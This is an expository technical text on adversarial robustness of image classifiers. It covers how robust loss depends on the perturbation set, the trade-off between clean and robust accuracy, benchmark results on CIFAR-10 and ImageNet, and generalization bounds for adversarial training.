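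## How robust loss and accuracy change with the size of the set

For fixed weights, enlarging S can only raise the robust loss. How fast it rises depends on how steep the loss is in the input. For one example, let h(v) again be the loss at perturbation v, and suppose that h changes by at most K times the distance moved (such a K is a Lipschitz constant of h). If S contains 0, then

h(0) ≤ max over v in S of h(v) ≤ h(0) + K·r.

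The left inequality holds because the adversary can leave the input unchanged, and the right one holds because no perturbation is longer than r. Averaging over the examples shows that G(w) is at least the clean loss (the average loss on unperturbed inputs) and at most the clean loss plus K·r.

The radius r is at most the diameter ρ, because 0 and the longest perturbation both belong to S. For a symmetric set r is ρ/2, so replacing r with ρ needlessly doubles the last term. But for an image whose values are all 0 or 1, clipping an ℓ∞ ball leaves a box with one corner at v = 0, so its Euclidean radius equals its diameter.

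The constant K must bound the slope of the loss everywhere in S, so it may be much larger than the slope at the original input. For a norm ball of radius r, the gradient g at v = 0 gives a sharper estimate. The linear approximation to the loss at v = 0 has maximum h(0) + r‖g‖_* over the ball, where ‖g‖_* is the dual norm of g. As in the one-step search, this approximation is off by at most β_v r²/2, where β_v now bounds how fast the gradient changes in the dual norm, so the true maximum is within β_v r²/2 of h(0) + r‖g‖_*. If the loss is convex in v, it never falls below its linear approximation, so h(0) + r‖g‖_* is a lower bound on the true maximum.

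For example, if a logistic regression model for CIFAR-10-sized images has all 3,072 weights equal to 0.01 and r = 8/255, the adversary can lower an image's margin by r‖w‖₁, or about 0.96, from 2 to 1.04.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.127 |
| Clean loss + r‖g‖_* | 0.242 |
| Exact robust loss | 0.304 |
| Clean loss + r‖g‖_* + curvature term | 0.358 |
| Clean loss + K·r, with the steepest slope in S | 0.379 |
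| Clean loss + K·r, with the steepest slope anywhere | 1.091 |

A similar calculation gives a lower bound on how far an input must move before the classifier changes its answer. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) states this known result. The bound is the smallest ratio, over all rival classes, of the predicted class's lead in score to the Lipschitz constant of that lead. It is a safe radius as long as it lies within the region where the constants hold. In the logistic example the ratio is 2/30.72 = 0.065, or about 16.6/255, and for a linear model it is exact. The safe radius can be small even when the Lipschitz constant is small, if the lead is small too.

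### Equal diameters, unequal harm

The diameter of S is a loose measure of harm because it is the longest distance in S, but harm depends on how far S extends in the direction that raises the loss. For example, let S be a line segment of length ρ centred on 0. The adversary can lower a linear classifier's margin by (ρ/2)‖w‖₂ if the segment is parallel to the weight vector w, but can't change the margin if the segment is perpendicular to w.

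Norm balls differ less, but still a great deal. The table compares three balls with a Euclidean diameter of 3.48, the diameter of the usual ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10. Each entry is the largest possible fall in the margin for a weight vector of Euclidean length 0.554.

| Ball | All weights equal | Weights in a random direction | One nonzero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 0.031 | 0.96 | about 0.77 | 0.017 |
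| ℓ₂, radius 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ℓ₁, radius 1.74 | 0.017 | about 0.07 | 0.96 |

The largest and smallest entries differ by a factor of √d, or about 55. When the weights point in a random direction, perturbations from the ℓ∞ ball do about 80% as much damage as those from the ℓ₂ ball, and perturbations from the ℓ₁ ball do about 7% as much.

### When the weights adapt

These bounds assume fixed weights, but training with a larger S can produce different weights. In the regression with one weight, the lowest robust loss is r² for r up to 1 and stays at 1 for every larger r, because the best weight is then zero.

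The best robust loss has an upper bound for any model that can give the same output for every input. For example, a network that gives ten classes equal probabilities has a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3, under every perturbation, so the best robust loss can't exceed that value however large ρ becomes.

By contrast, the clean loss of the best regression model jumps from 0 for every r below 1 to 1 for every r above 1. Making this model robust does not reduce its clean accuracy until the adversary can erase the input.

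### The distance between classes

In classification, the corresponding threshold depends on how far apart the classes are. If the adversary can turn an input x into an input x′ that belongs to another class, no classifier can be both accurate at x′ and robust at x, because labeling x′ correctly means mislabeling the perturbed x.

Robustness at both inputs fails even earlier, as soon as the adversary can move x and x′ to the same point. Then x + v = x′ + v′ for some v and v′ in S, so the distance between x and x′ is the length of v − v′, which is at most ρ. If two classes are more than ρ apart, the adversary therefore can't move an input from each to the same point, whatever the shape of S. For a norm ball of radius r, ρ is 2r in the ball's own norm, and the adversary can always move two inputs at most 2r apart to their midpoint.

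If all the classes are more than 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a classifier that picks the class containing the nearest possible input. An input that moves by at most r stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction doesn't change.

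Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four data sets. The last column, derived from their measurements, gives the largest radius at which no two training images of different classes have overlapping perturbation sets.

| Data set | Usual radius | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training images | Largest radius without collisions |
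|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

The training figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes, exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. At a radius of 16/255, the perturbation sets around some SVHN images of different classes would overlap, but no CIFAR-10 images of different classes would have overlapping sets.

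This separation is weaker than it may seem because the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the value that differs most. The CIFAR-10 figure means that any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness steps in at least one of their 3,072 values. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance but can't increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee separation for all the images the data could contain.

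### Is the trade-off inherent?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary networks. Tsipras and colleagues argued that this can be unavoidable. Their example, much like the artificial data of Balcan and colleagues, has one strong but imperfect input and many weak ones.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the first input equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 100 other inputs is 0.3 times the label plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that predicts the sign of the sum of these 100 inputs is right 99.87% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with r = 0.6 can shift the average of each of them from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the first input keeps 95% accuracy under the same attack, because a change of 0.6 can't reverse that input's sign.

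This conflict between clean and robust accuracy applies to every classifier. After the shift, the weak inputs of a +1 example have the same distribution as those of a −1 example, and only the first input is still evidence for +1. To classify the shifted example correctly, a classifier must rely on the first input over the weak ones. But it then also errs on clean −1 examples whose first input is wrong, which make up 5% of −1 examples. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the clean error, so a classifier with 99.87% clean accuracy has at most about 2.6% robust accuracy.

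Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, describe the example of Tsipras and colleagues as a conflict for linear classifiers, but this argument covers every classifier. A result by Nakkiran, which they also cite, does concern linear classifiers. For one particular problem, every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

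for some γ > 0. A linear classifier with no clean errors is thus wrong on every attacked input. Nakkiran concluded that robustness conflicts with simplicity, so a more complex classifier might achieve both.

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not inherent for benchmark images. The image classes they measured are separated, whereas in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close because normally distributed noise is unbounded. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods, which produce networks whose scores change too quickly around the data or that perform much better on training images than on new ones. The two results don't contradict each other, since they describe different kinds of data.

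A robust classifier can exist even if training can't find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of data distributions in which the sign of one input always gives the label, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn. Every distribution in the family also has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, but a program may not be able to learn it from data. Similarly, human vision shows that accurate and robust recognition is possible, but not how to learn it from labelled pictures.

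### Optimal classifiers for a small radius

When classes overlap, even the best classifier makes mistakes. The Bayes classifier minimizes the clean error by choosing the more likely class at every input. If the size r of the perturbation set is small, the classifier with the lowest robust error should be close to the Bayes classifier.

With two classes, a classifier amounts to a region A of inputs that it labels 1. Morris and Murray (2025), in *Uniform convergence of adversarially robust classifiers*, start from a known formula:

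robust error = clean error + r·P(A).

Here r·P(A) is the share of examples that A classifies correctly but that lie within r of its boundary, where the adversary can push them across. As r shrinks, P(A) approaches the length of the boundary (or its area, in higher dimensions), weighted by the density of the data along it. Adversarial training therefore favours short boundaries that avoid regions where the data is dense.

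A one-dimensional example has an exact solution. Let three quarters of the inputs belong to class 0 and follow a normal distribution centred on −1, and let the rest belong to class 1 and follow one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier predicts class 1 above a threshold. The adversary in effect moves both centres towards each other by r, so the best threshold is ln 3/(2(1 − r)).

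| r | Best threshold | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.549 | 12.70% | 12.70% |
| 0.1 | 0.610 | 12.73% | 14.56% |
| 0.5 | 1.099 | 14.83% | 22.25% |
| 1 or more | none (always answer 0) | 25% | 25% |

For small r, the threshold moves in proportion to r, but the clean error rises only in proportion to r², because the two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes threshold. At r = 1 the adversary can make the two distributions coincide, and the best classifier ignores the input, as in the regression.

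Morris and Murray prove that, in any number of dimensions, the optimal robust region converges to the Bayes region as r shrinks to 0, provided the Bayes classifier is unique and the data satisfy some regularity conditions. They measure convergence by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point in either region to the other region. Earlier results mostly bounded the volume where the robust and Bayes classifiers disagree, so the regions could still differ by long, thin spikes. Under further assumptions, the Hausdorff distance is at most of order r^(1/(d + 2)). For CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, this expression equals 0.999, so the rate gives no useful information about images.

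In October 2026, Morris and colleagues proved bounds whose exponents no longer depend on the dimension. The distance is at most of order r if the Bayes region has a smooth boundary, and at most of order √r if the boundary may have corners. These bounds hold for a ball in any norm, but the norm determines which boundaries count as smooth.

The proof compares the optimal region with the same region after a small ball is removed. Suppose the optimal region contains a point at distance D outside the Bayes region, and the ball is centered there with a radius proportional to D. Class 0 is more likely in the ball by an amount proportional to D, so removing the ball lowers the clean error by that much per unit of volume. But it also creates new boundary for the adversary to exploit, which adds error of order rd/D per unit of volume. Since the original region is optimal, the decrease can't exceed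 the increase, so D is at most of order √(rd). When the Bayes boundary is smooth, the ball's radius doesn't have to shrink with D. The added error is then of order rd per unit of volume, so D is at most of order rd.

Examples suggest that neither power of r can be improved, though the example for corners is a heuristic calculation. The constants also depend on the dimension. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, rd is 96 and √(rd) is almost 10, so the other constants would have to be very small for the theorem to restrict an image classifier. A version for finite data needs on the order of r^(−3d/2) examples when the boundary has corners, a number with more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore explains the trade-off in low dimensions but is of little use for images.

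Morris and colleagues describe the distance to the Bayes region as a loss of accuracy, but the error rate is less sensitive than this distance. Points near the Bayes boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class, as in the example with one input, so moving the boundary by D raises the clean error by only about D². This increase is of order r² in the smooth case and r in the other.

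### Accuracy at several radii

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used AutoAttack to attack the same networks with perturbation sets of different sizes. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks against an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 with ten PGD steps, using a loss that balances clean and perturbed images. Most networks also trained on synthetic images that a diffusion model (an image generator) produced from the same training data. The last row adds the paper's proposed method, which trains the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representation of each image.

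| Network and number of synthetic images | Clean | ℓ∞ 2/255 (ρ = 0.87) | ℓ∞ 8/255 (ρ = 3.48) | ℓ₂ 0.5 (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, none | 84.62% | 78.58% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 91.12% | 86.62% | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 92.44% | 88.38% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| ViT-B/2, 50 million | 94.35% | 91.10% | 71.31% | 72.00% |
| ViT-B/2, 50 million, with imitation | 95.13% | 91.74% | 72.03% | 73.68% |

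Accuracy falls faster as the radius grows. The ViT-B/2 network without imitation loses about 1.6 points for each 1/255 of radius up to 2/255, and about 3.3 points for each 1/255 after that.

The last column confirms that the diameter predicts harm poorly. An ℓ₂ ball with a diameter of 1 does almost as much damage to the ViT-B/2 networks as an ℓ∞ ball with a diameter of 3.48. On ImageNet, a ball with a smaller diameter can even do more damage. A ConvNeXt-B network trained at 4/255 with synthetic images and imitation had an accuracy of 76.30% on clean images, 67.48% under ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 2/255 and 56.42% at 4/255. An ℓ₂ ball of radius 2 reduced its accuracy to 47.64%, although that ball's diameter is only 4, compared with 6.1 for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. This is partly because these networks were trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations.

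Clean and robust accuracy rise together down the table, so more data and better training can improve both. They still don't close the gap to ordinary networks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and, where possible, matched the architecture exactly. For the exact matches, the average loss of clean accuracy was:

| Data set and perturbation set | Average loss of clean accuracy |
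|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points |

These averages include models from as early as 2018, so they overstate how much accuracy current methods lose. But the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ perturbations still average 5.9 points lower in clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%.

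### The best current results

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank classifiers that make no random choices, have usable gradients and run no optimization when they classify an image. In May 2026 the leaders were:

| Data set and radius | Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

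Bunzel instead names a MeanSparse model as the most robust for CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists the same model at 73.10%. RobustBench aims to report the lowest accuracy under any known attack, so its lower figure probably comes from a stronger attack.

The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who also trained on images from diffusion models. Huang and colleagues list a smaller network, a WideResNet-70-16, that reached 70.69% after 2,000 epochs with 50 million synthetic images. If an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, this run processed 100 million images and needed about 1.1 billion forward and backward passes. The network without synthetic images trained for a tenth as many epochs.

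The ImageNet leader uses MIMIR, a method based on masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, whose robust accuracy is 3.3 points lower, started from a network already trained on other images and then used 4 million synthetic ones.

Both figures have risen a long way since 2019, when TRADES, then a leading CIFAR-10 method, had 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy. The best models still show a trade-off between the two. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 1.5 points more clean accuracy than the CIFAR-10 leader and 4 points less robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to get every CIFAR-10 test image right at 8/255, so overlap between classes doesn't explain the 26% that the leader still gets wrong.

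## From training examples to new data

A network can resist attacks on nearly all of its training images and still fail on many new ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) reports that PGD training on CIFAR-10 can produce a network with about 96% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 47% on the test images. The robust generalization gap is the expected robust loss on a new example minus G(w), the average robust loss on the training examples. The accuracy gap here is about 49 percentage points, far more than is usual without an adversary.

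Longer training can widen the gap through robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack starts to fall on test images while it still rises on training images. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, credit the discovery to Rice and colleagues in 2020. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, observed it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. In their 200-epoch runs on the three smaller data sets, the decline began around epoch 100, when they cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.01. Tian and Mao trained CIFAR-10 networks with variants of PGD that use different ℓₚ norms to choose each step's direction, where p = ∞ gives the usual step along the sign of the gradient. Nearly all the variants with p of at least 1.3 produced gaps above 30 points, while the network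 trained with p = 1 generalized well. Robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, appears on new images even against the attack used in training.

Some of the gap may reflect a need for more data. Yin and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues about two classes that each follow a spherical Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. A fixed number of examples is enough to separate the classes without an adversary, but on the order of √d examples are needed with an ℓ∞ adversary.

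### Fitting random signs

A flexible class of models can fit patterns that exist only by chance. Rademacher complexity measures how well it does so. Give each training example zᵢ a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the model f in the class F whose outputs match the signs best:

complexity of F = (1/n) · average over the signs of [max over f in F of Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ)].

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

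robust loss on new data ≤ G(w) + 2 · (complexity of the robust losses) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For a linear classifier and an ℓ∞ ball, the worst-case margin is y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁. If the loss changes by at most 1/γ times the change in the margin, its complexity is at most 1/γ times that of the margins, so it is enough to study the margins. Let u be the sum of all σᵢyᵢxᵢ and s the sum of all σᵢ. Then

Σᵢ σᵢ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − r‖w‖₁) = w·u − r·s·‖w‖₁.

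The maximum of this expression over w is at most the maximum of w·u plus the maximum of −r·s·‖w‖₁. The w·u part gives the complexity without an adversary. The other part is 0 if s is positive, and r|s| times the largest allowed ‖w‖₁ if s is negative. Since s is negative at most half the time and |s| averages at most √n, the adversary adds at most

r · (largest allowed ‖w‖₁) / (2√n).

If the class contains all weights with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, the largest ‖w‖₁ is W·d^(1 − 1/p). Yin and colleagues give a term twice as large because their proof also counts a contribution when s is positive. They prove that the term is unavoidable up to a constant factor and that the adversary never lowers the complexity.

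For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, n = 50,000 and r = 8/255, the added term is:

| Limit on the weights | Dimension factor | Added complexity for W = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | 1 | 0.00007 |
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | √d = 55.4 | 0.0039 |
| ‖w‖∞ ≤ W | d = 3,072 | 0.22 |

The rows of the table describe three different classes of models, so they don't show that the same model generalizes 3,072 times better under one norm. A classifier whose weights all equal 0.01 belongs to the three classes only if W is at least 30.72, 0.554 and 0.01 respectively. At these minimum values, the added term is 0.0022 in every row. A limit on ‖w‖₁ has an advantage when a few inputs have most of the weight.

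In the middle row, the added term is Wρ/(4√n), since r√d is half the Euclidean diameter ρ of an ℓ∞ ball. The same formula holds for every S that is symmetric about zero, because the adversary can lower the margin by at most Wρ/2. The diameter can greatly overstate the harm to one fixed classifier, but this class also contains weights that point along the longest perturbation in S.

Yin and colleagues tested how dimension affects the gap, using linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. They shrank the images to 196 pixels or enlarged them to 3,136, and rescaled the values so that every image kept its Euclidean length. The gap grew with the number of pixels. For the same r, each fourfold increase in pixels doubles the Euclidean diameter of the ℓ∞ ball. In the enlarged images, four copies of each original pixel carry half its value, so changing all four by r affects a linear classifier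 as much as changing the original by 2r. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a stronger adversary more than the effect of dimension itself. In the same paper, an ℓ₁ penalty on the weights reduced the gap for linear classifiers and a four-layer network.

For ReLU networks, Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity is at least a constant times

P · (‖X‖/n + r√(d/n)),

where P limits the product of the layers' largest stretching factors and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values. The term r√d is again ρ/2. But this is a lower bound on the flexibility of a whole class, and the network that training selects from it may have a much smaller gap.

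Another measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, it doesn't depend on S. Cullina and colleagues showed that an adversary doesn't increase it, so the resulting bound is of order √(d/n) for every r.

### A grid in place of the set

Linear classifiers have an exact formula for the worst perturbation. For other models, *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) replaces S with a finite list of perturbations. As with sampling, if K is the steepest slope of the loss and every v in S is within b of a listed perturbation, searching only the list lowers the maximum by at most Kb.

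The diameter and the dimension limit how long the list must be. Choose points of S that are more than b apart until no more fit. Every other point of S is then within b of a chosen one. The balls of radius b/2 around the chosen points don't overlap, and they all fit in a ball of radius ρ + b/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most

(1 + 2ρ/b)^d

chosen points. This argument needs S to be bounded but not convex, and it works in any norm.

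A grid with ten values per coordinate covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius r to within r/10, and for CIFAR-10 it has 10^3,072 points. If N is the number of points, the maximization over S becomes an ordinary learning problem with nN examples, one for each pair of a training image and a listed perturbation. The bound depends on roughly the square root of ln(nN), so it grows slowly with N.

A linear model with ‖w‖₁ ≤ W shows where the logarithm comes from. We can approximate w·x by drawing k of the d inputs at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute weights, multiplying each value by W or −W, and averaging the results. For any one example, the probability of a large error shrinks exponentially as k grows, so k only needs to grow in proportion to ln M for the approximation to be accurate on M examples at once. There are about (2d)^k such averages, so on M examples the infinite class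 behaves like a finite one, with the logarithm of its size proportional to ln M.

The next table shows how much the factor √ln(nN) exceeds √ln n for n = 50,000:

| Perturbations | N | ln N | Increase in the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10, ten values per coordinate | 10^3,072 | 7,074 | 25.6 times |
| corners of an ℓ₁ ball, which are enough for a linear model | 6,144 | 8.7 | 1.3 times |
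| image transformations with four parameters, 1,000 values each | 10^12 | 27.6 | 1.9 times |
| 20 words with five options each | about 10^14 | 32.2 | 2.0 times |

Mustafa and colleagues analyze the four-parameter case, which includes rotation and shearing. The small number of parameters matters here, not the distance in pixel space.

Halving the radius of the ℓ∞ ball while keeping the spacing reduces √ln(nN) by only 16%. The radius matters more through the length of the perturbed inputs. For linear classifiers with Euclidean length at most W and inputs no longer than X, the bound of Mustafa and colleagues is of order

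W(X + r√d)·√d / (γ√n),

ignoring logarithms. The r√d is half the diameter, and the other √d comes from the size of the grid. The bound is therefore worse by √d than that of Yin and colleagues, which doesn't need a grid. In return, the method covers networks of any depth and perturbations that aren't additions to the input. For certain smooth losses, Mustafa and colleagues also prove that the gap shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n when the robust training loss is zero.

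### Changing one training example

The bounds so far apply to every model in a class, regardless of how it was trained, so they can't explain why longer training hurts. Algorithmic stability measures how much the result of a training procedure changes when one training example is replaced. If the expected loss on any input changes by at most ε, the expected generalization gap is also at most ε.

Suppose training takes T gradient steps of size η ≤ 1/β, each on one randomly chosen example, and the loss is convex and β-smooth in w, with gradients in w of norm at most B. Without an adversary, a step on an example that both data sets share never moves the two weight vectors further apart. A step on the differing example happens with probability 1/n and adds at most 2Bη to their distance. The expected distance is therefore at most 2BηT/n, and the gap is at most B times that.

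An adversary may choose different perturbations, v and v′, for the same example in the two runs. If both runs used v, the step wouldn't increase their distance. Switching one of them to v′ moves its result by at most ηCρ, where C again limits how fast the gradient in w changes as the perturbation moves. The gap is then at most

BηT · (Cρ + 2B/n).

The term with ρ grows with training time and doesn't shrink with more data. Xiao and colleagues derived it from the kinks in the robust loss, where the gradient can jump by up to Cρ. The regression with one weight shows the effect at r = 0.5. Weights of 0.99 and 1.01 have different worst perturbations, and one gradient step of size 0.1 moves them to 1.04 and 0.86, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to about 0.19.

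Xiao and colleagues add a term to their bound for an imprecise search for the worst perturbation, and conclude that training with weak attacks generalizes worse. The argument above doesn't need this term, because any two perturbations in S are at most ρ apart, whether or not they are the worst ones. Their conclusion also doesn't follow from an upper bound, since a larger bound doesn't imply a larger generalization gap.

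The bound does give a reason to stop early. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Adding the usual bound on the optimization error gives a total excess loss of at most

BηT(Cρ + 2B/n) + D²/(ηT) + B²η,

which is smallest at

T = D / (η√(BCρ + 2B²/n)).

With plenty of data, quadrupling the diameter halves the best training time and roughly doubles the excess loss. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the generalization gap.

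In experiments with a constant step size and radii from 2/255 to 10/255, Xiao and colleagues found that robust test accuracy fell faster for larger radii. The decline was roughly proportional to T for small radii and closer to √T for large ones. They also constructed losses for which the distance between the two weight vectors is at least of order ηCρ√T + ηBT/n. The first term doesn't depend on n, but this doesn't prove that part of the gap itself would remain with more data. For linear classifiers with weights of limited length, the Rademacher bound shrinks to zero as n grows, however long training lasts.

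### How fast the perturbation moves

Tian and Mao remove the term that doesn't shrink with n by measuring how sensitive the search is to the weights. Suppose that when the weights move by some distance, the perturbation moves by at most q times as far. For weights that are nearly equal, this is a much smaller change than ρ. In the convex case, the distance between the two weight vectors is then at most

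(2B/(βn)) · Σₜ (1 + qC/β)^t, summed over t from 0 to T.

This bound shrinks like 1/n but grows exponentially with training time. If the loss isn't convex in w, the 1 in the brackets becomes a 2.

The sign function in PGD makes q infinite, because a tiny change in the weights can reverse the sign of a gradient and move a pixel by a whole step. Tian and Mao therefore count only changes in the weights larger than some c, for which q is at most ρ/c. When they also use PGD to measure the loss, a term of up to Kρ remains no matter how large n is. This term isn't needed for the true robust loss, which changes by at most B times the distance between two sets of weights, even when the worst perturbation jumps across S.

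To test whether the sign function causes robust overfitting, Tian and Mao replaced it with tanh(γx), a smooth curve that approaches the sign function as γ grows. Smaller values of γ gave smaller gaps. Robust overfitting appeared at γ = 100,000 but not at γ = 10. But networks trained with a small γ were vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on their training images. When gradients are small, tanh(γx) is small too, so these networks probably trained on weaker perturbations. The experiment therefore changed both the sensitivity of the search and the strength of the attack, either of which could explain the smaller gaps.

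### Moving the whole data distribution

Tu, Zhang and Tao, in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, treat an attack as a change in the data distribution. For fixed weights, moving every example to its worst allowed position produces a new distribution, on which the ordinary loss equals the robust loss on the original. The new distribution depends on the weights, but it is always within Wasserstein distance r of the original. This distance is the smallest average distance examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. The robust loss is therefore at most the largest ordinary loss over all distributions within r of the original.

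The advantage of this larger problem is that it has a simple dual form. Charge the adversary a price λ for each unit of distance, and let it move each example wherever it likes. The largest loss is

min over λ ≥ 0 of [λr + average over examples of the largest (loss − λ · distance moved)].

If the loss has slope at most K, setting λ = K makes every move unprofitable and gives the clean loss plus K·r. For new data, Tu and colleagues add an ordinary complexity term, a term for the confidence level, and

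12√π · Λ · D_Z / √n.

D_Z is the diameter of the space of all labelled examples, not of S, and Λ is the width of the range that contains the optimal Lagrange multiplier. If the loss is at most 1, Λ is at most 1/r, so this term can shrink as the adversary gets stronger. Tu and colleagues attribute this to many models performing alike under a very strong attack. In the regression example, the best weight is zero once r exceeds 1.

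A limit on the average movement is much weaker than a limit on each example. Suppose every input is at distance 1 from a classifier's boundary. If each input can move by at most r = 0.5, no perturbation causes an error. If only the average movement is limited to 0.5, an adversary can move half the inputs to the boundary and leave the rest unchanged. In the examples of Tu and colleagues, the adversary can also change a label, which counts as a movement of only 1. The usual ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10 has a Euclidean radius of 1.74, so an adversary allowed that much average movement could change every label. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose.

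In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) bound the final robust loss by an average of the losses during training plus a weighted sum of the shifts between successive distributions of adversarial examples, measured by Wasserstein distance. When the training losses are weighted equally, later shifts count more. Their theorem concerns the true data distribution, so it describes unstable training but not the gap between training and test data.

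### Reaching the best possible test loss

A model with a small gap can still perform badly on new data if its training loss is high. In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, Li and Telgarsky (2023) prove that adversarial training can approach the lowest robust loss that any function can achieve on new data. The perturbation sets don't have to be convex, but they must be closed and nonempty, lie within the range of valid inputs, and never suddenly grow when the input changes slightly.

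The theorem covers two-class problems and ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay near their random starting values. It assumes early stopping and a search that always finds the worst perturbation. The size of S enters through the longest Euclidean perturbation r. For a network with m hidden units and a target accuracy α, the number of examples must be of order

max(1, r·m) · R²/α²,

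where R measures the complexity of a nearly optimal function. Without an adversary the width m drops out, but with one, a wider network needs more data. Li and Telgarsky show that letting the width grow like √n is enough for the robust loss to converge to its optimum.

Li and Telgarsky also qualify the objection that no convex loss is a good surrogate for classification error under attack. They prove that a classifier with nearly optimal convex loss always has nearly optimal error once its decision threshold is set correctly. Suppose the input is 1 or −1, a fair coin toss decides the label, and the adversary can turn either input into the other. A classifier with a score of 0.001 at 1 and −0.001 at −1 has almost the lowest possible robust logistic loss, yet the adversary can make it wrong every time. Moving the threshold so that the classifier always gives the same answer reduces the error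 to ½, the best possible.

### Bounds against measured gaps

The table evaluates the bounds for CIFAR-10-sized images, with n = 50,000 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information. The linear classifier has two classes, a weight vector of Euclidean length 0.554, γ = 1 and inputs with about the same Euclidean length as a mid-grey image. Other unknown constants equal 1.

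| Bound | Result |
|---|---|
| Rademacher, linear classifier | 0.16, of which S contributes 0.004 |
| Covering, linear classifier | more than 100 |
| Stability with the term Cρ, convex loss, η = 0.01 | above 1 after 29 steps |
| Stability with the sensitivity q, loss not convex | above 1 after 14 steps, even with no adversary |
| Transport | one term alone can reach 3.1 |

With batches of 128 images, 29 steps are less than a tenth of an epoch, whereas robust overfitting begins around epoch 100. Li and Telgarsky's theorem is also far from practice. For R = 1 and α = 0.1, it requires about 100 million hidden units and 300 million images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

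Only the Rademacher bound for linear classifiers gives a usable number, and S contributes less than half a percentage point to it. None of these bounds predicts the gaps of 30 to 49 points measured for deep networks. Most of them do predict that the gap grows with the size of S, as Yin and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues found in their experiments. Because most of the bounds share this prediction, those experiments can't show which explanation is right.
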